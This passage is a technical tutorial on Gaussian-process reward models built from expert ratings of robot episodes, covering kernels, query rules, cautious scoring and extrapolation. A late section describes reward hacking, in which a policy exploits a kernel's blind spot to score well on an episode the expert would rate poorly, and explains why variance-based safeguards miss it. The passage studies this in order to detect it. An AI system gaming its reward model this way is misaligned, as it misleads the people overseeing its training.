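| Duplicate episodes | Eigenvalues near 0, and errors that are much smaller for single ratings than for whole policies | Merge the duplicates and their ratings |
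| One feature dominates | Removing the other features barely changes the matrix | Standardise the features, and take logarithms of very uneven ones |

Centring removes what all the episodes have in common. Let a(x) be the average kernel value between x and the recorded episodes, and let b be the average over all pairs of recorded episodes. The centred kernel is

k(x, x′) − a(x) − a(x′) + b

The centered kernel is valid because it equals the dot product of the episodes' feature vectors after the average vector is subtracted from each. Its values may be small, so the signal variance needs resetting after centering.

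Episode length is sometimes relevant to the rating. A walking robot that stays upright has longer episodes than one that falls, and the expert may rate it higher for that reason. A kernel can then seem to measure the quality of movement when it only measures how long the robot stays upright. If length matters to the expert, it should be a separate feature.

If the expert rated an episode n times, we replace the ratings with their average and use s²/n as the average's noise variance. Konyushkova and colleagues treat repeated test runs of a policy the same way.

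A negative eigenvalue around 10⁻¹⁵ times the largest one is rounding error, and adding a tiny number to the diagonal removes it. Mutoh and Heo add 10⁻⁸. A negative eigenvalue of much larger magnitude means the kernel is invalid. Clipping sets the negative eigenvalues to zero and rebuilds the matrix. Shifting adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which changes only the diagonal of the matrix.

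Clipping does little harm to the matrix for the three short episodes that make the warping kernel invalid, because it changes no entry by more than 0.015. Shifting would add 0.92 to every diagonal entry of the matrix for the recordings of people jumping. Those entries are 1 before the shift, so almost half of each episode's prior variance would then be unrelated to any other episode. Clipping would probably distort that matrix less than shifting would.

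Both repairs fix one particular matrix, not the kernel itself, so we have to repair the matrix for rated and unrated episodes together. Adding a recording can then change the scores of all the others. While recordings are still coming in, it is better to switch to a valid kernel, such as the global alignment kernel or a squared exponential on distances to fixed landmarks.

### Sums and products of kernels

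One kernel might compare routes and another might compare forces. Adding them lets a rating inform the predicted scores of episodes with a similar route or similar forces, whereas multiplying them requires both to be similar.

For example, suppose A is the only rated episode and a new episode follows the same route with completely different forces. With a product, the new episode's predicted score stays at the prior mean of 5.0, with a standard deviation of 3.0. With a sum that gives each part half the prior variance, the predicted score is 6.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Sums therefore make better use of a few ratings, as long as the parts contribute separately to the score. A product is better when one factor changes the other's effect on the score, as when a broken glass cancels the credit for a graceful route.

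The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Nine features have 36 pairs, and there are 511 products if we include single features and larger groups. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* when tuning nine controller settings for a simulated drone. They grouped the products by the number of settings in each, which gave nine kernels, and ranked these by how well they fitted an initial sample of trials. The search then used only the best of them.

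Each new part of a kernel also adds settings. A product of two squared exponentials has two length-scales and one variance, while a sum has two of each. The signature kernel of Toth and Oberhauser, cut off at level 4, has five variances, a weight for time, and the settings of the kernel on states.

Even a useless extra setting raises the maximised log marginal likelihood by about half a unit on average, so a gain of less than 2 is weak evidence that the setting helps. A specific failure is a better reason to add a part to the kernel. For example, the current kernel may treat two episodes as the same when the expert rates them very differently. The simpler kernel is still preferable unless the new part separates those episodes and also improves predictions for policies left out of the fit.

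### Choosing a first kernel

The table gives a starting point for each kind of task. If more than one row applies, it is best to start with the kernel for the property that matters most to the expert and add another only if the tests show it is needed. Every kernel also has to beat a model that gives all episodes the average rating. Once there are hundreds of ratings, an ensemble of neural networks is also worth testing in the same way.

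| Property of the task | First kernel to try | Baseline it must beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score adds up over steps | Sum kernel on states | Linear regression on one total, such as steps spent at the goal |
| Order matters but speed doesn't | Signature kernel without time, after rescaling the coordinates | Kernel on visit counts, which ignores order |
| Speed or hesitation matters | Signature kernel with time, multiplied by a kernel on waiting time | Recordings stretched to equal length and compared step by step with a linear kernel |
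| The policies are known, and their typical score is what counts | exp(−d̄/ℓ), where d̄ is the average difference between their actions in shared states | Separate estimate for each policy, with no sharing between policies |
| The recordings are camera images | Squared exponential on the averaged output of a frozen encoder | The same kernel on a random projection of the images |
| Episode lengths vary but shouldn't affect the score | Averaged or cosine-normalised kernel on states | Linear regression on the number of steps |

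## Choosing which episodes to rate and passing scores to the learner

A fitted Gaussian process also shows which rating to ask for next. Let c(x, x′) be the covariance between the scores of x and x′ that remains after the ratings collected so far. If the expert rates x, the variance of the score of x′ falls by

c(x, x′)² / (c(x, x) + s²)

A rating is therefore most useful when the kernel relates the episode to others whose scores are still uncertain. Suppose the kernel again uses final position, A and D are rated, and two unrated recordings end at 3 and 5. Rating the recording that ends at 3 would cut the standard deviation of its own score from 2.45 to 0.93, but would cut that of the other recording's score only from 3.00 to 2.97. Rating B would cut the standard deviation of B's score from 0.95 to 0.69.

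Reducing uncertainty isn't enough, though. A precise score for a hopeless episode does little for a robot that is trying to improve.

### Ranking the candidates

Bayesian optimisation ranks candidates with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful it would be to evaluate each one. Write μ(x) and σ(x) for the predicted score and its standard deviation, f* for the best predicted score among the rated episodes, and z for (μ(x) − f*)/σ(x). Three common choices are:

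probability of improvement = Φ(z)

expected improvement = (μ(x) − f*) Φ(z) + σ(x) p(z)

upper confidence bound = μ(x) + b σ(x)

Here p is the standard normal density and b is a multiplier that the user picks. Unlike probability of improvement, expected improvement takes into account how large the improvement might be. The upper confidence bound scores each episode as if the model had underestimated it.

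| Episode | Predicted score (standard deviation) | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound, b = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 7.7 (0.95) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 9.6 |
| C | 2.3 (0.95) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2 |
| Ends at 3 | 6.8 (2.45) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 11.7 |
| Ends at 5 | 5.0 (3.00) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 11.0 |

Probability of improvement picks B, which this kernel can't distinguish from A. The formula treats f* as a known number, so it gives B an even chance of beating A although the model assigns the two exactly the same score. The other rules pick the episode that ends at 3.

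On the simulated five-joint arm, Daniel and colleagues found that these rules differed little in final performance but greatly in the number of ratings they used. The upper confidence bound used the most. Probability of improvement used the fewest and ended with slightly worse performance than the others. The multiplier b probably explains part of the upper confidence bound's high count. With five features, 20 ratings and a 10 per cent failure probability, the formula Daniel and colleagues recommend gives a b of about 5.8, so the rule nearly always chooses unfamiliar episodes.

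Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can evaluate any input. Daniel and colleagues choose only among episodes the robot has already recorded, because the movements that would produce a given set of fingertip forces are unknown. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, remove this restriction by also learning a model that predicts outcomes from controller settings. Their method chooses new settings by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about both the outcomes and the user's preferences. They tested it only on simulated users, who compared outcomes instead of rating them.

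### Deciding whether to ask at all

An acquisition function always has a top candidate, even when no rating is worth the expert's time. Daniel and colleagues therefore add two stopping conditions. After each batch of episodes, they find the top candidate among all recorded episodes, including the rated ones. If the expert has already rated it, they stop until the next batch. Otherwise they ask for a rating only if

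σ(x) / s > λ

where s is the standard deviation of the rating noise and λ is a threshold. After each new rating they refit the model and look for the next candidate.

On the simulated arm, performance was stable for λ up to 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 halved the number of ratings but moderately reduced performance, which started to degrade at 2. The robot failed to learn the task when λ was changed by an order of magnitude. In the real grasping experiment, however, the robot learned with λ = 3, so a threshold tuned on one task may not suit another. Stopping at an already rated candidate also saved many ratings without reducing final performance.

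Two inconsistencies matter when programming this rule. First, the pseudocode divides σ(x) by the noise variance instead of its square root, which makes the ratio 20 times too small for the simulated expert's noise standard deviation of 20. Second, the 2014 paper leaves rating noise out of σ(x), while the 2015 version includes it. For B, with s = 1, the ratio is 0.95 without the noise and 1.38 with it, so at λ = 1.1 only the 2015 formula would trigger a rating request.

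A greedy ranking can also cause the stopping conditions to end the search too early. With the 2014 formula, A and B tie for the highest probability of improvement, and the search stops whichever is chosen. The expert never sees the episode that ends at 3, although its standard deviation is well above the threshold.

### Asking for the rating that would change the policy

A rating can improve the model without affecting what the robot does next. Daniel and colleagues introduced expected policy divergence in 2015 to avoid paying for such ratings. For each candidate x, the method imagines a rating, refits the Gaussian process and works out the policy πₓ that the learner would adopt. It compares this with π₀, the policy that the learner would adopt without the new rating:

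EPD(x) = E[ KL(πₓ ‖ π₀) ]

The average is over the ratings that are plausible for x under the model. If no candidate reaches a threshold κ, the expert is not asked to rate an episode.

Suppose the learner gives each of the four unrated episodes a weight proportional to exp(score), and makes future behaviour resemble them in proportion to those weights. B gets 66 per cent of the weight and the episode that ends at 3 gets 29 per cent. For ratings one standard deviation above and below each prediction, the average divergence is 0.31 for the episode that ends at 5, 0.29 for the one that ends at 3, 0.007 for B and less than 0.001 for C. With κ = 0.02, the value that Daniel and colleagues used for the arm, only the two unfamiliar episodes are worth rating.

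The calculation needs a policy update for every candidate and every imagined rating. Daniel and colleagues limit the computation by imagining only two ratings, as in the example. An imagined rating equal to the prediction would not help, because it would leave every predicted mean unchanged. Using only the lower rating worked about as well as using both, while using only the higher one led to more questions. Ten random ratings also worked but took more computation. For policies with more than about 20 parameters, calculating the divergence directly can be numerically unstable, so Daniel and colleagues compare the weights on the episodes instead.

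On the arm, expected policy divergence achieved the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer ratings. Its rating requests stopped at around episode 400, when the policy had settled, whereas those from probability of improvement continued to refine the reward model. Daniel and colleagues then removed the rule about already rated candidates and used both methods to select from all past episodes, not just the latest batch. This almost doubled the number of ratings needed with probability of improvement but left the number for expected policy divergence about the same.

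Expected policy divergence reduced the number of ratings most clearly on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift the pole directly, so the robot had to swing it backwards first. It did slightly better there than probability of improvement, with less than half the ratings. On a real pendulum with a one-metre pole, the robot learned the swing-up in all three trials, with about eight ratings on average. The real-robot trials had no comparison method, so they show that a few ratings can be enough but not that the query rule was responsible. The threshold κ was 0.02 for the arm, 0.001 for the simulated pendulum and 0.005 for the real one, which suggests that it needs tuning for each task.

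### Separating the policies that might be best

A rating that changes the policy a lot doesn't necessarily improve it much. Lindner and colleagues instead ask for ratings that help to decide between policies that could plausibly be the best. They draw several reward functions at random from the Gaussian process and train a policy on each. From these candidates they take the two whose difference in expected return is most uncertain:

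π₁, π₂ = the pair with the largest Var[ G(π₁) − G(π₂) ]

where G is a policy's expected return. They then choose the query that would leave this variance smallest. With the sum kernel, an episode's return is one of the possible queries, and the variance formula at the start of this section gives the exact reduction.

The toy episodes show how this differs from asking the expert to rate the most uncertain episode. Here the expert has again rated only A, and the model uses the sum kernel on one-hot positions. One candidate policy produces B, which is (0, 0, 1, 2), and another produces (0, 1, 2, 2). The model predicts a score of 8.6 for both episodes, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.45.

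| Episode to rate | Standard deviation of its score | Standard deviation of the gap afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | 4.35 | 2.45 |
| D | 2.63 | 1.20 |

The score for waiting at 1 is more uncertain, but both policies visit 1 exactly once, so rating that episode can't help to choose between them. D is the better episode to rate, even though it is a bad one, because its rating shows how much time at 0 is worth. After the expert rates D 2, the model predicts a score for (0, 1, 2, 2) that is 4.3 points higher than the alternative's.

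Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated 20 short clips of behaviour. The table shows how far the final policy's return fell short of the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the method chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most uncertain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
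| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Separating candidate policies, retrained 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Separating candidate policies, trained once | 7.6 | 12 |

The two standard rules did no better than random choice, because they used ratings on parts of the corridor that didn't matter for the policy. In small grid worlds the method also beat expected policy divergence, which required too much computation to run on the corridor. But training candidate policies is slow, and the full version took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

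These tests suit the model unusually well because the program's ratings were sums of step rewards that the kernel could represent. In the small environments, the method led to better policies than the alternatives, but its reward model usually had a larger error over the whole state space. Spreading the ratings more widely would be better for someone who wants reliable scores for every recording, not just a good policy.

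A recent theoretical result supports the focus on plausible policies. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies which steps to label in a fixed set of recordings. Under a linear model, it bounds the learned policy's shortfall by two terms. The first depends only on the recordings. The second is proportional to the root-mean-square uncertainty about the reward over the states that the optimal policy visits, so uncertainty about other states doesn't affect the bound.

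Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy will visit, so their method labels steps that are both uncertain and likely to lead to states the current model values highly. With few labels, it performed almost as well as full labelling. But each label is the reward for one step, not a rating of a whole episode. Other current work, such as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), uses neural networks and learns from comparisons. Evidence on choosing whole episodes to rate still comes mostly from the older experiments.

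### Choosing a weighted sample

Some learners need the average over a batch of episodes more than they need the best episode. Policy gradient methods, for example, improve a policy by averaging a correction over many runs. Hayakawa and Morimura choose a few episodes whose weighted average should match the average of the whole batch. For N episodes, a chosen subset I and weights wᵢ, the kernel gives the expected squared error:

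E[ ( (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) − Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) )² ], where j covers all N episodes and i covers only those in I

Minimising this error is called kernel quadrature. It uses only kernel values, so the episodes can be chosen before any are rated. If the expert can rate only two of the four toy episodes, the best choice under the sum kernel with v = 3 is A with weight 5/8 and D with weight 3/8. The weighted average has an expected error of about 0.31 points, ignoring rating noise. C would do just as well as A, and rating both A and C would waste a rating under this kernel.

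In each round of the full algorithm, the robot runs 64 episodes. Kernel quadrature picks eight, a program computes their rewards, and the learner updates the policy with the weighted corrections. The new rewards also update a neural network inside the kernel. One version of the algorithm models returns. Another models step rewards, uses the predicted rewards for all 64 episodes, and corrects the prediction error with the real rewards from the eight chosen episodes.

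Hayakawa and Morimura tested both versions on four simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, and controlling a hopper, a running robot and a walker. They ran each task ten times, with 500 rounds per run. In most cases, using all 64 rewards worked best, followed by the step-reward version, the return version and ordinary learning from eight episodes. Kernel quadrature therefore recovered part of the benefit of a large batch with an eighth of the reward calculations.

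The method still uses 4,000 scored episodes per run, each with a reward for every step instead of a single rating. It also assumes that a subset that represents the scores well will represent the policy corrections well, although the corrections also depend on the actions. Comparing 64 episodes of 1,000 steps with one another takes about two billion evaluations of the state kernel in every round, so the method is worthwhile only when scoring takes a great deal of time or money.

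### Mean scores or cautious scores

Once the expert has answered, the learner needs one number for each episode. Daniel and colleagues give it the predicted mean. A more cautious option is a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a specific penalty for learners that maximise

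average score − β KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

This is the usual way to train language models on human feedback. They imagine an adversary who can make the scores worse than the model believes, but pays β times the KL divergence between the altered distribution of scores and the original one. For a Gaussian prediction, the worst case is

μ(x) − σ(x)² / 2β

A large β returns the mean, and a small β heavily penalizes uncertainty. They acknowledge that using the same β for the policy and the adversary is a choice made for convenience and doesn't follow from the derivation.

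| Episode | Mean | Mean − one standard deviation | Variance penalty, β = 3 | Variance penalty, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| C | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Ends at 3 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Ends at 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 1, the episode that ends at 5 scores below the lowest rating the expert can give. A Gaussian has no lower limit, so the penalty can exceed any loss possible on the expert's rating scale.

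*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) includes a small test of cautious action selection. Choosing actions by the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations beat choosing by the mean alone at all five sample sizes, though the advantage shrank from 0.053 to 0.004 as the data grew. With the least data, the cautious rule chose a poorly covered action 23 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the mean.

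A cautious score makes most sense when no more ratings are coming. While the expert is available, a learner that avoids every uncertain episode will rarely produce the recordings that most need rating. A reasonable compromise is to train on the mean while collecting ratings, then use a cautious score to choose the final policy.

The penalty should apply to the policy's average score, not just to each episode separately. If ten episodes each have a standard deviation of 3 and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.95. But if the kernel treats the ten as identical, the standard deviation of the average stays at 3, and running the policy more often won't reduce it.

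### When the policy leaves the rated region

As a learner improves, it will produce episodes unlike the rated ones. With a squared exponential kernel, the predicted scores for these episodes return toward the prior mean. Daniel and colleagues set that mean to zero on a scale from −1000 to 1000, so an unfamiliar grasp gets a higher predicted score than any grasp with a negative score. This encourages exploration early on, which is useful as long as the expert rates the new grasps the robot tries.

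The sum kernel extrapolates much further. After the ratings of A and D, each visit to position 2 adds 2.8 points to the predicted score. A robot that stands at 2 for 100 steps therefore has a predicted score of about 290 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 108. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 181. The mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a lower confidence bound with a small multiplier keeps rising as the robot waits longer. A variance penalty would eventually reverse this because it grows with the square of the number of steps, but fixing the episode length or averaging over steps is simpler.

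Daniel and colleagues use relative entropy policy search as the learner. It limits the KL divergence between each policy and the next so that old ratings stay relevant, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. The penalty in Hahami and colleagues' formula discourages this total drift by measuring distance from a fixed reference policy.

Rating unfinished episodes has the additional problem that the chance of a half-finished task ending well depends on which policy finishes it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates this effect from the model's ordinary prediction error, and reports a positive bias when the labels come from a different, weaker policy. Rating complete episodes avoids this problem.

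### Exploiting a similarity that the expert doesn't share

Caution only helps where the model is uncertain. The kernel on visit counts treats A and C as the same episode, so a policy that always produces C gets A's predicted score of 7.1, with a standard deviation of 0.89. Suppose the expert would give C a 2 because the robot is walking away from its goal. If C uses slightly less energy and the learner also tries to save energy, the learner will switch from A to C with no drop in the predicted score.

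This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. The safeguards described so far all miss it:

- C's standard deviation is only 0.89 times the rating noise, so the 2014 query rule doesn't ask about it at λ = 1.1.
- Any uncertainty penalty lowers the scores of A and C equally.
- An imagined rating of C moves both scores together, so expected policy divergence can't detect that the expert would prefer A.

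All of them rely on the kernel that contains the error, so a check has to be independent of it. The simplest is to have the expert rate a few randomly chosen episodes from each new policy, whatever their predicted variance. If the policy always produces C, one rating is enough, because the model predicts 7.1 with a standard deviation of 1.34, including noise, and a rating of 2 is 3.8 standard deviations below that. If only 30 per cent of the episodes exploit the error, five randomly chosen episodes will include at least one that does 83 per cent of the time.

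The kernel needs to change, because adding the new rating to the same model would lower the predicted score of both A and C to 4.8, though only C has the fault. A kernel on transitions, for example, already gave C a predicted score of 2.5 before the expert had seen it.

### When to ask for more ratings

| Event | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| A new policy's episodes have a high predicted variance | Rate the ones most likely to affect the choice of policy |
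| A random check misses its prediction by three standard deviations or more | Rate more of that policy's episodes and look for a missing feature |
| The robot or its sensors change | Rate new episodes, and check that the features still mean the same thing |
| The goal changes | Rate old episodes again, because their ratings answer a different question |
| The session is long, or a new rater takes over | Repeat a few early episodes to measure the shift in scale |
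| The kernel changes | Refit it to the existing ratings |

The query rule of Daniel and colleagues never selects the same episode twice, so it can't correct a careless rating. If the only goal is to predict scores, repeats are usually a poor use of the expert's time. A second rating of A would cut the standard deviation of its score from 0.95 to 0.69, a much smaller gain than from rating the episode that ends at 3. But a rating is worth requesting again if it strongly affects which policy the learner will choose.

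The expert should also judge the original recording where possible. Daniel and colleagues instead had the robot repeat a selected episode for the expert to watch. If the repeat goes differently, the expert's rating of the repeat is paired with the features of the original run.
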